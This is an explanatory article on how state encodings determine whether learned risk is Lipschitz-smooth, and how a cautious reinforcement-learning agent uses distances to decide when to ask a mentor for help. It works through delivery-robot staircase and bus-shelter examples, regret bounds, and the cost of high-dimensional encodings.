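# How state encodings determine whether learned risk is smooth

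## States, encodings and smooth risk

In machine learning, an agent is a system, such as a delivery robot or the software of a self-driving car, that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and favour those that bring reward. Trial and error fails where one mistake does permanent damage, because a robot wrecked by a fall down a staircase cannot try again. In such places, an agent has to apply what it has learned about some situations to others, usually by treating similar situations alike. Engineers define similarity by encoding each situation as a list of numbers and measuring the distance between lists. Researchers study which encodings make danger change gradually with distance, because only then is safety in one situation evidence of safety in a nearby one.

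### A robot at the top of the stairs

Delivery robots sometimes fall down stairs. In June 2024, the city council of Gumi, South Korea, lost a document-carrying robot that had apparently fallen down a two-metre staircase. Investigators were still looking for the cause when The Star published *South Korea administrative robot defunct after apparent suicide* (2024). The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists a Starship robot that reportedly fell off stairs on the UCLA campus (*Incident 519*).

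When a robot of this kind is on a landing, its state is its situation at that moment, including whatever affects what happens next: its position, its speed, the weight of its load and whether the floor is wet. Its raw features are the numbers it receives before any processing, such as pixel brightness, laser ranges and wheel speeds. Raw features usually contain less information than the state. For example, a single camera frame shows the robot's position but not its speed. In *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Echchahed and Castro (2025) therefore treat an observation as a partial and possibly noisy summary of the state. They also describe a common remedy, frame stacking, which gives the agent its last few observations together so that it can recover what one frame omits.

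An encoding is a function that turns a state or an observation into a list of numbers on which the agent computes distances. If a neural network learns the function from data, the result is an embedding. An encoding can drop, combine or rescale its inputs. In the survey's driving example, a camera picks up the colour of buildings and the kind of roadside trees, but a good encoding discards these and keeps the traffic lights, the pedestrians, and the positions and velocities of vehicles. Unless stated otherwise, distance means the straight-line distance between two lists.

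Risk is the probability of catastrophe from a given state and action, where catastrophe means harm that nobody can undo. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, count anything from a crashed robotic vehicle to a cyberattack on infrastructure as a catastrophe. They take the chance of avoiding catastrophe at each time step, given that none has happened so far, and multiply these chances to get the overall chance of avoiding it. Small risks add up quickly. An agent that runs a risk of 0.001 on each of 1,000 steps has only about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

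The time horizon over which risk is measured also matters. A robot sliding down an icy ramp towards the stairs may face no risk in the next second but be almost certain to crash within ten. To cover both immediate failure and later risk, *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) replaces a single danger score with a probability distribution over how far away the nearest unsafe state is.

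### Why every estimate is an inference

If the robot had only ten sensors, each with 100 possible readings, there would be 10^20 possible combinations. A robot that read all ten sensors once a second for ten years would record about 315 million combinations. Real robots have cameras, and images allow far more combinations. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) assume that an agent in the real world will probably never see exactly the same state twice. They contrast this with earlier guarantees that assume a finite number of states, so that an agent with enough time can ask a supervisor about each one.

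Even repeated visits to a state would not reveal its risk directly. The 2024 paper by Plaut, Zhu and Russell points out that an agent observes only whether a catastrophe happened, not how probable it was. A robot that crossed a wet landing once without falling has learned only that the risk was below one. To estimate the risk more precisely, it has to pool that crossing with similar ones, and "similar" again means close in some encoding.

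Much of the theory takes the distance between states as given. *Learning to Control in Metric Space with Optimal Regret* (2019) covers agents whose states may be raw-pixel images or robot positions and velocities. It assumes a distance under which closer states have similar values, where the value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from it. How useful such proofs are in practice depends on the distance supplied.

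### What smooth risk means, in numbers

Risk is smooth if, for every pair of states s and s′ and every action a,

|risk(s, a) − risk(s′, a)| ≤ L × distance(s, s′),

where the distance is between the two encodings. Mathematicians know this condition as Lipschitz continuity. The smoothness constant L is the most that risk can change per unit of distance, so a smaller L means smoother risk. A close relative of this inequality, local generalization, concerns how well a supervisor's advice carries over to nearby states.

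Back on the landing, let the encoding be a single number, the distance to the top step in metres, and let the action be "roll forward for one second". Illustrative figures for a robot moving at 0.2 metres per second:

| Distance to the edge | Risk of a fall |
|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 0.001 |
| 1.0 m | 0.02 |
| 0.5 m | 0.10 |
| 0.25 m | 0.35 |

Between two metres and one, risk changes by 0.019 per metre. Between one metre and half a metre, it changes by 0.08 over 0.5 m, or 0.16 per metre. Over the last stretch, it changes by 0.25 over 0.25 m, or 1.0 per metre. The constant L must be at least as large as the steepest of these rates, so it is at least 1.0. We assume that 1.0 holds everywhere.

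The robot is now 0.4 m from the edge, where it has never been. The risk at 0.5 m is known to be 0.10, and that point is 0.1 m away, so the risk here is at most 0.10 + 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.20. This upper limit rises quickly with distance. At 0.9 m from the known point it reaches 1, and the inequality no longer rules anything out.

A strict safety limit shrinks the useful range much further. Suppose the robot must keep its risk below 0.05 and knows one spot with a risk of 0.02. With L = 1.0, it can conclude only that spots within 3 cm are safe. If L were 0.02, roughly the rate on the far half of the landing, it could conclude the same for everything within 1.5 metres. A single L must be large enough for the steep edge, so it shrinks the range everywhere else too. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, 2021) distinguishes uniform Lipschitz continuity, which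 uses one constant for the whole space, from a local version that allows each neighbourhood its own constant.

### Smoothness belongs to risk and encoding together

If the robot approaches the same landing at 1.4 metres per second, its risk for the same action one metre from the edge might be 0.80, compared with 0.02 at the slow speed. Under the one-number encoding, the distance between these two states is zero. Smoothness would require their risks to differ by at most L times that distance, which is zero for any L, so risk is not smooth under this encoding once speeds vary.

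If speed is added as a second coordinate, the two states are 1.2 units apart. The gap of 0.78 then needs a constant of only 0.65, and L = 1.0 covers all five of the example's states. Only the encoding has changed, not the stairs or the robot, so a claim that the risk is smooth is incomplete unless it specifies the encoding. The X-ray example from Plaut and colleagues, discussed in a later section, shows the same for tumour size.

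For the same reason, L can be used to test encodings. *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a language model write code for candidate encodings, computes a Lipschitz constant for each coordinate with respect to the reward, and gives these constants to the model so that it can remove unhelpful coordinates in the next round. The paper uses reward rather than risk, but the same reasoning applies to risk.

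A low L can be misleading, however. Measuring the landing in centimetres instead of metres reduces L from 1.0 per metre to 0.01 per centimetre, with no gain in safety or knowledge. The relevant quantity is L multiplied by the distances between states the agent actually meets. Le Lan and colleagues work out the two extremes. If every state is exactly 1 apart from every other, any risk function is smooth with L = 1, since probabilities never differ by more than 1, but the agent learns nothing about one state from another. If the distance between all states is zero, a single observation carries over to every state, but only a constant risk function is smooth. Most of the difficulty is in finding a useful encoding between these extremes.

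### Wrongly near and wrongly far

Two states are wrongly near if their distance is small although their risks differ. The slow and the fast robot were an example. This error endangers, because the agent extends a verdict of "safe" to a state that is not, and the small distance gives it no reason to slow down or call for help. (The error can also run the other way and make the agent needlessly timid, which is a cheaper mistake.)

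An apparent real case occurred in Chicago on 22 March 2026, when a Serve Robotics delivery robot drove through the glass of a bus shelter. Two days later, a Coco Robotics robot broke the glass of another shelter. Nobody was hurt in either crash (Fox Business, *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*). In *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), on the site of the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, says that all three of the robot's internal sensors failed at once and that its video showed glass that was hard to see. Vijay Kumar, the university's dean of engineering, adds that winter dirt and snow make such glass easier to detect, but a rainstorm can undo this. A natural reading is that clean glass and open air produced nearly the same raw features, so an encoding built on those features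 alone could not have distinguished them. The Coco crash is a less clear example because a remote operator had chosen to steer through the shelter.

Serve responded by making its robots slow down around bus shelters. This effectively adds a coordinate, nearness to a known shelter, which separates two states that the other sensors don't distinguish.

Learned encodings can create the same error by themselves when training maps different states to the same point. *Deep SPI* (2025), which trains a model of the environment alongside the agent, includes a theorem that addresses this problem. If changes to the agent's behaviour are limited, lowering the model's prediction losses makes it more likely that states close in the encoding also have close values.

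Two states are wrongly far if their distance is large although the agent can safely treat them alike. For example, if a building has the same staircase on every floor and the encoding includes height above the street, the identical landing five floors up is about 15 m away, far beyond the earlier inequality's 0.9 m limit. The robot then wastes data learning each landing from scratch, or wastes a supervisor's time by asking about each one. This rarely causes an accident directly, and it can be detected by counting the robot's questions, whereas a wrongly near pair may go unnoticed until something breaks.

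Two states count as alike only if every action the agent might take carries similar risk in both. Rolling forward can be equally risky on a landing with a drop on the left and on one with a drop on the right, while turning left is dangerous on the first and safe on the second. An encoding that merged the two landings because rolling forward is equally risky on both would misrepresent the risk of turning left.

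### True risk, estimated risk and behaviour

People also use "smooth" of a learned estimate and of an agent's behaviour, and neither follows from a smooth true risk.

The smoothness of the true risk depends on the world and the chosen encoding, so more training doesn't change it unless the training changes the encoding. A learned estimate can be smoother or rougher than the true risk. For example, a safety critic, a learned function that estimates future risk from a state and action, could output 0.01 for everything. It would be perfectly smooth, with L = 0, but too low by 0.34 at a quarter of a metre from the stairs. A network that fits a handful of examples badly can also produce estimates that change sharply where the true risk changes gradually. Forcing an estimate to be smooth helps only if the true risk is about as smooth. Under the encoding without speed, any estimate must give the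 slow and the fast robot the same number, and an average of 0.41 would be badly wrong for both.

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks actions. *Long-term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2024) gives the policy its own Lipschitz condition, with a separate constant. The difference between the actions chosen in two states may be at most that constant times the distance between the states. Risk can be smooth even if the policy does not meet this condition. The risk on the landing rises gradually, yet a robot whose only actions are "advance" and "stop" has to switch abruptly somewhere. Le Lan and colleagues prove more generally that if the states form one connected space and the actions are separate options, a continuous policy without randomness must take the same action everywhere, so this robot would always advance or always stop. The result does not apply to robots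 that can vary their speed gradually, but smoothing can still cause problems for them. *HG2P* (2024) describes penalties that researchers use to keep successive actions similar, and repeats an earlier finding that overly strong constraints make a policy stop adapting to its state.

When risk is measured over more than one step, it also depends on the policy. Consider a robot that brakes only when its sensor reads less than 0.5 m. Its future from 0.51 m may be very different from its future from 0.49 m, so the long-run risk of the same first action can jump even though the physics is smooth. Theorem 1 of Le Lan and colleagues gives the matching condition for reward. Continuous rewards and transitions are enough to make the optimal value continuous, but for the value of a particular policy to be continuous, the policy must be continuous too.

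Let γ, a number below 1, be the weight on the next step relative to the present one, and let L_P bound how fast the outcomes of nearby states diverge. The optimal value is guaranteed to be Lipschitz continuous if γL_P is below 1. For the value of a fixed policy with Lipschitz constant L_π, the condition is that γL_P(1 + L_π) is below 1. With γ = 0.9 and L_P = 1, the optimal value meets its condition at 0.9, but a policy with L_π = 0.5 gives 1.35 and has no guarantee. Anyone who claims that long-run risk is smooth therefore has to say which policy takes over after the first action.

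## How a cautious agent uses similarity to decide when to ask for help

If risk is smooth, an agent that knows the risk in one state can bound the risk in nearby ones. But it must first learn the risk in some states, and it can ask someone rather than learn by having accidents. It has to ask often enough to be safe, but not so often that it is of little use. Plaut and colleagues have the agent use the distance between states to decide when to ask. Their 2024 paper, presented at ICML in 2025, deals only with avoiding catastrophe. Their 2025 paper, published in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2026, adds the goal of earning reward.

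### A mentor in place of trial and error

Suppose an agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the state gives no clue which is which. No learning rule can guarantee a good outcome here. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and group earlier guarantees by the assumption used to avoid it. The most common assumption is that the agent can recover from any error, for instance because someone periodically resets it. Other work assumes that the agent knows a safe policy from the start. Plaut and colleagues make neither assumption. Their agent starts with no knowledge of its environment and gets a single attempt, but it can ask a mentor for help.

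At each of T steps, the agent observes its state and decides whether to ask. If it asks, the mentor shows the action they would take in that state. The agent never observes its reward or its risk, so the mentor's answers are its only feedback. (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, study a similar choice for software that sorts text queries: call a costly expert, or guess and get no feedback.)

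Plaut and colleagues judge the agent only against the mentor, so the mentor may make mistakes. The agent's regret is the logarithm of the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the logarithm of the agent's. If the mentor's chance is 0.99 and the agent's is 0.97, the regret is about 0.02. An agent with zero regret is as likely to cause a catastrophe as its mentor, which is dangerous if the mentor is reckless. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues therefore recommend a mentor who is almost always safe for high-stakes applications, and suggest that if no such person exists, perhaps nobody should deploy the agent.

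As T grows, both the share of steps on which the agent asks for help and its total regret must fall towards zero. Learning theory usually requires only that average regret per step falls to zero, which is far too lenient here. An agent that errs on 0.1% of a million steps makes 1,000 errors. If each error has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent avoids catastrophe with a probability of about 0.00004.

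"As T grows" means that someone who plans a longer deployment can choose stricter settings at the outset, and that with those settings the total regret over the whole deployment is smaller. It doesn't mean that regret shrinks while the agent is running.

### Local generalization

Write m(s) for the mentor's action in state s. Local generalization holds with constant L if, for every pair of states s and s′,

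|risk(s, m(s)) − risk(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′).

If the agent in state s copies what the mentor did in state s′, its risk differs from the risk of the mentor's own choice in s by at most L times the distance between the two states. Plaut and colleagues write the condition in terms of the chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is one minus the risk, so the size of the difference is the same.

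The local generalization inequality resembles the one for smooth risk, but it compares two actions in the same state rather than the same action in two states. A mentor who always stops satisfies local generalization with any L, however sharply the risk of advancing changes between states, because m(s) and m(s′) are the same action and the left-hand side is zero.

Smooth risk isn't enough for local generalization either. Suppose advancing has a risk of 0.5 in every state and stopping has a risk of zero, so each action's risk is constant and therefore smooth. If the mentor stops in s but carelessly advances in s′, a millimetre away, an agent in s that copies the action from s′ raises its risk from zero to 0.5.

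An optimal mentor, meaning one who always takes the least risky action, rules this out. If the risk of every action is smooth with constant L, local generalization then holds with constant 2L. Let d be the distance between s and s′:

- risk(s, m(s′)) ≤ risk(s′, m(s′)) + Ld, because risk is smooth;
- risk(s′, m(s′)) + Ld ≤ risk(s′, m(s)) + Ld, because the mentor's choice is the least risky one in s′;
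- risk(s′, m(s)) + Ld ≤ risk(s, m(s)) + 2Ld, because risk is smooth.

The copied action can't be less risky than the mentor's own choice in s, so the gap lies between 0 and 2Ld. This is Proposition E.1 in the appendix of the 2024 paper. Smooth risk therefore implies local generalization, but the converse is false. The mentor who always stops is a counterexample, even if stopping is always the safest action.

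The factor 2L cannot be made smaller in general. Suppose that turning left and turning right both carry a risk of 0.10 in s′, and the mentor happens to turn right. With L = 1.0, a state at distance 0.1 from s′ may have a risk of 0.00 for left and 0.20 for right. Copying "right" there carries 0.20 more risk than turning left, which is exactly 2 × 1.0 × 0.1.

Much of the earlier work on asking for help relied on Bayesian inference instead. The agent starts with a probability for each way the world might work and updates these probabilities as it learns. This works only if the possibilities it starts with include the true world, or something close to it, and a computer can finish the calculation. Local generalization is easier to use because it requires only distances, but it depends entirely on those distances being right.

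### One step of the algorithm

The algorithm in the 2025 paper is built around a default learner, which can be any method that predicts the mentor's actions well when no single error is costly. The agent also keeps a memory of states in which it asked because they were unfamiliar, along with the mentor's answers. At each step:

1. The agent observes its state.
2. The default learner proposes an action.
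3. The agent looks in its memory for states in which the mentor took that same action, and measures the distance to the nearest one.
4. If this distance is greater than a threshold ε, or if the memory holds no such state, the agent asks. It takes the mentor's action and stores the state and the answer.
5. Otherwise, the agent takes the proposed action.

For example, let L = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. The default learner proposes "advance", and the nearest stored state in which the mentor advanced is 0.06 away. This is within the threshold ε, so the robot advances. By local generalization, its risk is at most 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03 above that of the mentor's own choice. For any distance within the threshold, the excess is at most 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. This bound covers only the risk added to the mentor's, so if the mentor's choice has a risk of 0.01, the robot's total risk is at most 0.06.

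Now suppose the learner proposes "turn left" in the same state. The stored state 0.06 away doesn't help, because the mentor advanced there, which revealed nothing about turning. If the nearest state in which the mentor turned left is 0.4 away, the robot asks for help. It judges familiarity by the state and the proposed action together. An agent that checked only whether it had been in a similar state before would have turned left without any evidence that this was safe.

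The default learner needs its own feedback, so it also requests the mentor's answer on an average of k randomly chosen steps. In the version the paper describes in full, the learner starts with a large set of equally weighted candidate policies and picks its proposal at random in proportion to their weights. After each of these random requests, it multiplies the weight of every policy that disagreed with the mentor by about 0.37. It then rescales the weights to add up to one, so policies that keep disagreeing soon lose almost all influence.

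If a random request for help falls on a familiar step, the agent sees the mentor's answer but still takes the proposed action. This keeps the analysis simple, but the proof would also hold if the agent took the mentor's action instead.

### Few errors, each of them cheap

The extra risk of 0.05 can arise only when the default learner makes a prediction error, meaning that it proposes an action the mentor would not have taken. If the proposal matches the mentor's action, the agent takes that action whether or not it asks, so there is no extra risk. Without this restriction, the agent could face an extra risk of 0.05 at every step, which would be ruinous over a thousand steps.

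Theorem 5 of the 2025 paper combines these facts. If R is a limit on the expected number of prediction errors, then

total extra risk ≤ L × ε × R.

For the logarithmic regret defined earlier, the right-hand side is divided by the smallest chance of avoiding catastrophe across all states and actions. The agent needs both the default learner, which keeps R small, and the distance test, which limits the harm from each error. Making 20 errors in a million steps is excellent by ordinary standards, but without the distance test each one could be fatal.

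With L = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and 20 errors, the limit on total extra risk is 1.0, which is no reassurance at all. Lowering ε to 0.001 brings it down to 0.01, but the agent has to ask more often. Up to a constant factor, the expected number of questions is at most

k + R + (number of actions) × (D/ε)^n,

where D is the diameter, the largest distance between any two states the agent meets, and n is the number of coordinates in the encoding. (If the diameter varies by chance, the theorem uses the average of D^n.)

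The first term counts the default learner's random requests. The second counts unfamiliar states in which the proposal was wrong, which can't outnumber the errors. The third counts unfamiliar states in which the proposal was right. Any two of these with the same mentor action must be more than ε apart, because otherwise the agent would have found the earlier one in its memory and not asked about the later one. So the count for each action can't exceed the number of points that fit into the region with gaps wider than ε. If the encoding is a single coordinate and D is 10, that limit is 100 when ε is 0.1 and 10,000 when ε is 0.001. With n coordinates, the limit grows as the nth power of 1/ε, which is the main obstacle to using the method. The paper's conclusion suggests giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking.

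To meet both demands, Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)) and k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a single coordinate and a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives a threshold of 0.001, about 32 prediction errors, about 32,000 questions and a total extra risk of about 0.03 × L. In a longer deployment the default learner makes more errors, but the total extra risk falls because the threshold shrinks faster than the number of errors grows.

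The 2025 paper extends this to reward by applying local generalization to outcomes. It requires that a copied action lead to nearly the same probability of each outcome as the mentor's own action. It proves that the same algorithm's loss of reward is at most about T times its total extra risk, where the loss is measured against a mentor who starts from the same state and acts independently. The average loss per step therefore falls to zero. The proof relies on the agent never observing its risk. Its behaviour can't depend on which outcomes count as catastrophes, so one run satisfies the limit for every definition of catastrophe, including "ending up somewhere the mentor would not have gone".

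The comparison with a mentor on a separate path is also stricter than some earlier definitions of regret, under which an agent that has fallen into Hell counts as a success from then on because no one could do better from there.

### Why a change of units gains nothing

Rescaling the coordinates does not improve this guarantee, just as switching from metres to centimetres on the landing lowered L without making anything safer. Multiplying every coordinate by a constant c changes L to L/c and D to cD. If ε also becomes cε, L × ε and D/ε stay the same.

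| | Metres | Centimetres |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.5 per m | 0.005 per cm |
| ε | 0.1 m | 10 cm |
| D | 10 m | 1,000 cm |
| L × ε | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| D/ε | 100 | 100 |

If someone switches to centimetres but leaves ε at 0.1, the extra risk per error drops from 0.05 to 0.0005, and D/ε rises from 100 to 10,000. The robot is safer only because the threshold is now one millimetre, which makes it ask far more often. Setting ε to 0.001 in metres would have the same effect. In the published settings, ε depends only on T and n, so switching to centimetres would also make the regret limit 100 times smaller and the last part of the limit on questions 100^n times larger.

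If a designer will accept extra risk τ per error, the threshold is τ/L, and the number of unfamiliar states the agent has to ask about grows as (LD/τ)^n. To reduce the number of questions without accepting more risk, an encoding has to reduce L × D or the number of coordinates, n. It can only do this by changing which states are near each other relative to the rest. Stretching the coordinates along which risk changes and shrinking the others can help, but stretching all of them equally leaves L × D unchanged because the units of distance cancel.

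### When asking rarely cannot work

Local generalization alone doesn't guarantee success. Theorem 4.1 of the 2024 paper describes a world in which local generalization holds and the mentor is perfectly safe, yet every agent that asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero almost certainly causes a catastrophe.

The states in this world are random points on a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of the two actions is safe. The other is slightly risky, with the risk highest in the middle of the section and zero at both ends. The safe action can therefore switch from one section to the next without a jump in risk, so the agent learns nothing about other sections from an answer in one.

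Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, L = 1, and the agent asks for help 100 times. A wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000 of causing catastrophe. But the agent has to guess in at least 9,900 of the sections, so it takes the wrong action on about 495,000 steps. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe for all million steps is about four in a million, while the mentor is certain to avoid it. Asking a few hundred more times would barely change the agent's chance.

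In this example, the mentor's policy is too complicated to learn from a few answers. The positive results therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known, sufficiently simple class. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of states on which policies in the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. For rules of the form "stop if you are closer to the edge than some distance", the VC dimension is 1. In the example, it equals the number of sections, which grows without limit as T increases.

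A finite VC dimension is enough for the main theorems if the states don't concentrate too heavily in any small region. If an adversary may choose each state exactly, the theorems need a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition. The Littlestone dimension is the number of errors that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. It is infinite even for the simple stopping rule, because the adversary can keep choosing states closer and closer to the unknown stopping distance.

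Local generalization still makes the stopping rule workable. An appendix to the 2024 paper gives a separate algorithm for states on a line. The robot divides the line into short intervals, asks once in each interval it enters and reuses the answer there. After it has used an interval a set number of times, it splits the interval in half and asks again where needed. It may make many errors near the stopping distance, but they happen in shorter and shorter intervals, so each one adds less risk. Unlike the main theorems, this result has no unstated constants. For a line of length 1, a million steps, L = 0.5 and a mentor who switches action once, one choice of settings guarantees at most about 158,000 questions and a total extra risk of at most 0.002. The robot therefore asks on up to about 16% of its steps, which is a lot of work for the mentor but much less than full supervision.

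Without local generalization, a simple policy class does not help. In Theorem E.2 of the published 2024 paper, the mentor takes one action inside a single hidden section of the line and another action everywhere else, and any departure from the mentor's choice is immediately fatal. The class of such policies has a VC dimension of only 2, and the states are again random. With the same million steps, 10,000 sections and 100 questions, the agent has about a 99% chance of never asking in the hidden section, which it will visit about 100 times. It fails if it uses the ordinary action there, and it almost certainly fails if it tries the special action in a section where it hasn't asked, because that section is almost certainly the wrong one. The default learner could get nearly every step right and the agent would still fail, because an error is fatal no matter how close the state is to one where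 the agent has asked.

### An oracle for distances

Designers rarely have an encoding in which local generalization holds, and an X-ray example in the 2025 paper shows that even a single measurement, such as the size of a spot, can be a poor encoding. Plaut and colleagues respond that a suitable encoding has to exist, but nobody needs to be able to write it down, because the agent never handles it. The agent's only operation on states is the search in step 3, which can use a nearest-neighbour distance oracle, meaning any procedure that returns the distance from the current state to the closest stored state with the right action. The agent doesn't need to know L either. Plaut and colleagues admit that providing such an oracle is far from trivial, but argue that detecting unfamiliar states is easier than constructing a full encoding. The 2024 paper similarly suggests that the score from an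 existing detector of unfamiliar inputs could replace the distance.

The defence is right about what the program has to compute, but the encoding still matters because the oracle has to return distances from an encoding in which local generalization holds. A program that compares raw pixels is also a distance oracle, but local generalization may fail in that encoding. Although the agent can run without knowing L, its designers need some idea of L to work out how safe a given ε is.

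The 2025 paper concedes most of this in its conclusion. Its proof needs perfectly computed distances, which the paper compares to a perfect detector of unfamiliar states, and it calls building such a detector a major open problem. The paper also assumes that the agent observes its state completely and knows the class of policies that includes the mentor's, and it says that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

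The guarantee depends on the oracle being perfect. If the oracle can report a distance that is too short by up to δ, a stored state that seems to be within ε may really be ε + δ away, and each prediction error can add as much as L × (ε + δ) in extra risk. With L = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that limit rises from 0.05 to 0.075, which is tolerable for one step but much worse over long deployments. The guarantee needs ε to shrink as T grows, but δ stays fixed while the limit on the number of errors keeps rising, so the limit on total extra risk grows with T instead of falling to zero. Distances that are too long do less harm, because they only make the agent ask for help more often.

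When an encoding places two states too close together, δ can be as large as the true distance between them. If a robot can't tell clean glass from air, and its mentor once advanced through open air, the robot will find a close match in its memory when it reaches the glass wall of a bus shelter. If the default learner then proposes "advance", the robot won't ask for help.

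## Why the number of dimensions matters

An encoding can fail because it has too many coordinates, even if its distances are perfect. A cautious agent treats a state as familiar only if it lies within ε of a stored one, so its stored states have to cover the whole region in which it works. The number needed grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, n. With one or two coordinates the agent needs a modest number of stored states, but with ten it spends most of its time asking for help.

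### Covering a region with balls

A ball of radius ε is the set of all points within ε of its centre, such as an interval on a line or a disc on a plane. Each stored answer makes the states in one ball familiar, at least when the agent proposes the same action again. The covering number of a region is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that together contain it.

Suppose a region's sides all have length 1 and ε is 0.1. On a line, each ball is an interval of length 0.2, so five cover the region. On a square, each ball is a disc with an area of about 0.031, so at least 32 are needed, and a simple grid of 64 is enough. In ten dimensions, each ball's volume is so small that at least 3.9 billion are needed, and the grid method uses 1.1 trillion. Halving ε roughly doubles the count on the line, quadruples it on the square and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten dimensions.

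The exponent in this growth is the covering dimension. Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal (2008), in *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces*, define it as the smallest d for which the number of sets of diameter r needed to cover the space grows no faster than r^(−d). For an n-dimensional cube with ordinary distances, d equals n. But covering dimension depends on how distance is measured, not just on the number of coordinates. For example, a line has covering dimension d if the distance between x and y is |x − y|^(1/d), a result left as an exercise in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019).

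This limits what a designer can gain by changing the distance to make a steep risk look smooth. Suppose the risk at a point x metres past the start of a wet patch is √x, for x up to 1. The risk rises infinitely steeply at the start, so no constant L works with ordinary distance. If the distance is √|x − y| instead, L = 1 works. But a ball of radius 0.1 now spans only 2 cm, so it takes 50 balls to cover the metre instead of five. At a radius of 0.01, it takes 5,000 instead of 50. Dividing the radius by 10 now multiplies the number of balls by 100 instead of 10, as in a two-dimensional problem.

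### How often the agent asks

With the settings Plaut and colleagues chose for their algorithm, the number of questions over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the rate per step falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table ignores constants and shows the threshold and the rate for a million steps, then the number of steps needed for the rate to drop to 10%, which would be 10^(2n+2).

| Coordinates (n) | Threshold ε | Share of steps with a question | Steps needed for a 10% rate |
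|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3% | 10^4 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10% | 10^6 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 53% | 10^22 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 93% | 10^202 |

At one step per second, a million steps take less than 12 days, while 10^22 steps take over 300 trillion years. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" in T when n is large.

The shares in the table are minimums, because the default learner's random requests alone take up that share of steps. Its questions about unfamiliar states add to the total.

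The limit on those additional questions is much higher than it appears in the table, which omits constants that grow with n. The proof encloses all the states the agent meets in one ball and bounds how many points fit inside with gaps wider than ε. For one coordinate, this multiplies (D/ε)^n by 1.5, where D is again the largest distance between two states the agent meets. For ten coordinates, the factor is about 1,100. D also tends to increase with n. If every coordinate runs from 0 to 1, opposite corners are √n apart, so D^n can reach 100,000 for ten coordinates. Together, these factors give a limit of about 30 trillion questions per action for a million steps, which is too high to have any effect.

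The safety guarantee weakens at the same pace. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the upper bound on total extra risk is L × T^(−1/(2n+2)). Over a million steps, that is 0.03 × L for one coordinate and 0.53 × L for ten. An agent with ten coordinates asks on more than half of its steps and still has a weaker guarantee than an agent with one.

Other settings would not help much. The limit on prediction errors is roughly one divided by the rate of random requests, so the limit on total extra risk is roughly L × ε divided by that rate. The limit on risk shrinks only if the rate stays well above ε. But ε can't fall below about T^(−1/n), because there would then be more cells to cover than steps. The guarantee therefore requires a rate of random requests above about T^(−1/n), which is about 25% for a million steps and ten coordinates.

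### Whether any method could avoid the growth

Part of the need for so many measurements comes from the smoothness assumption itself. Suppose a learner has measured the risk exactly at fewer than 3.9 billion points in the ten-dimensional cube. Balls of radius 0.1 around these points can't cover the cube, so it contains some point c with no measurement within 0.1. Now consider two possible risk functions. One is zero everywhere. The other is zero except within 0.1 of c, where it rises in a cone to a peak of 0.1 at c. Both are smooth with L = 1 and agree with every measurement, so no method can determine from the measurements which one is the true risk.

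Noise increases the number of samples needed. In *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, Stone (1982) determined how fast the best possible method can learn an unknown function of n variables from N noisy samples. If the function is p times differentiable, the error shrinks as N^(−p/(2p+n)). Lipschitz smoothness corresponds roughly to p = 1, which gives N^(−1/(2+n)). Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 then requires 1,000 samples for one variable and a trillion for ten.

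Extra smoothness can offset extra dimensions, because the exponent in Stone's formula depends only on the ratio of n, the number of variables, to p, the number of times the function is differentiable. A function of ten variables that is ten times differentiable has the same exponent as a function of one variable that is differentiable once. Designers of cautious agents can rarely use this, because danger tends to have edges, such as the top of a staircase, and a risk that turns sharply at an edge isn't differentiable there.

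Kleinberg and colleagues study multi-armed bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of many options and sees a random payoff. In their example, a website picks from thousands of banner ads and assumes that similar ads attract similar numbers of clicks. The learner's regret is the payoff it loses by not always picking the best option. If average payoffs are smooth, a simple method achieves a regret of about t^((d+1)/(d+2)) after t rounds, where d is the covering dimension. The method tries only the points of a fixed grid with gaps of width δ. Over t rounds, it loses up to about δt because the best option may lie between grid points, and about √(t/δ^d) while it finds the best grid point. These losses balance when δ is t^(−1/(d+2)).

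For a d-dimensional cube, the best any method can achieve in the hardest cases is an average loss per round of about t^(−1/(d+2)) after t rounds. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the average loss after a million rounds is 0.01 in one dimension and 0.32 in ten.

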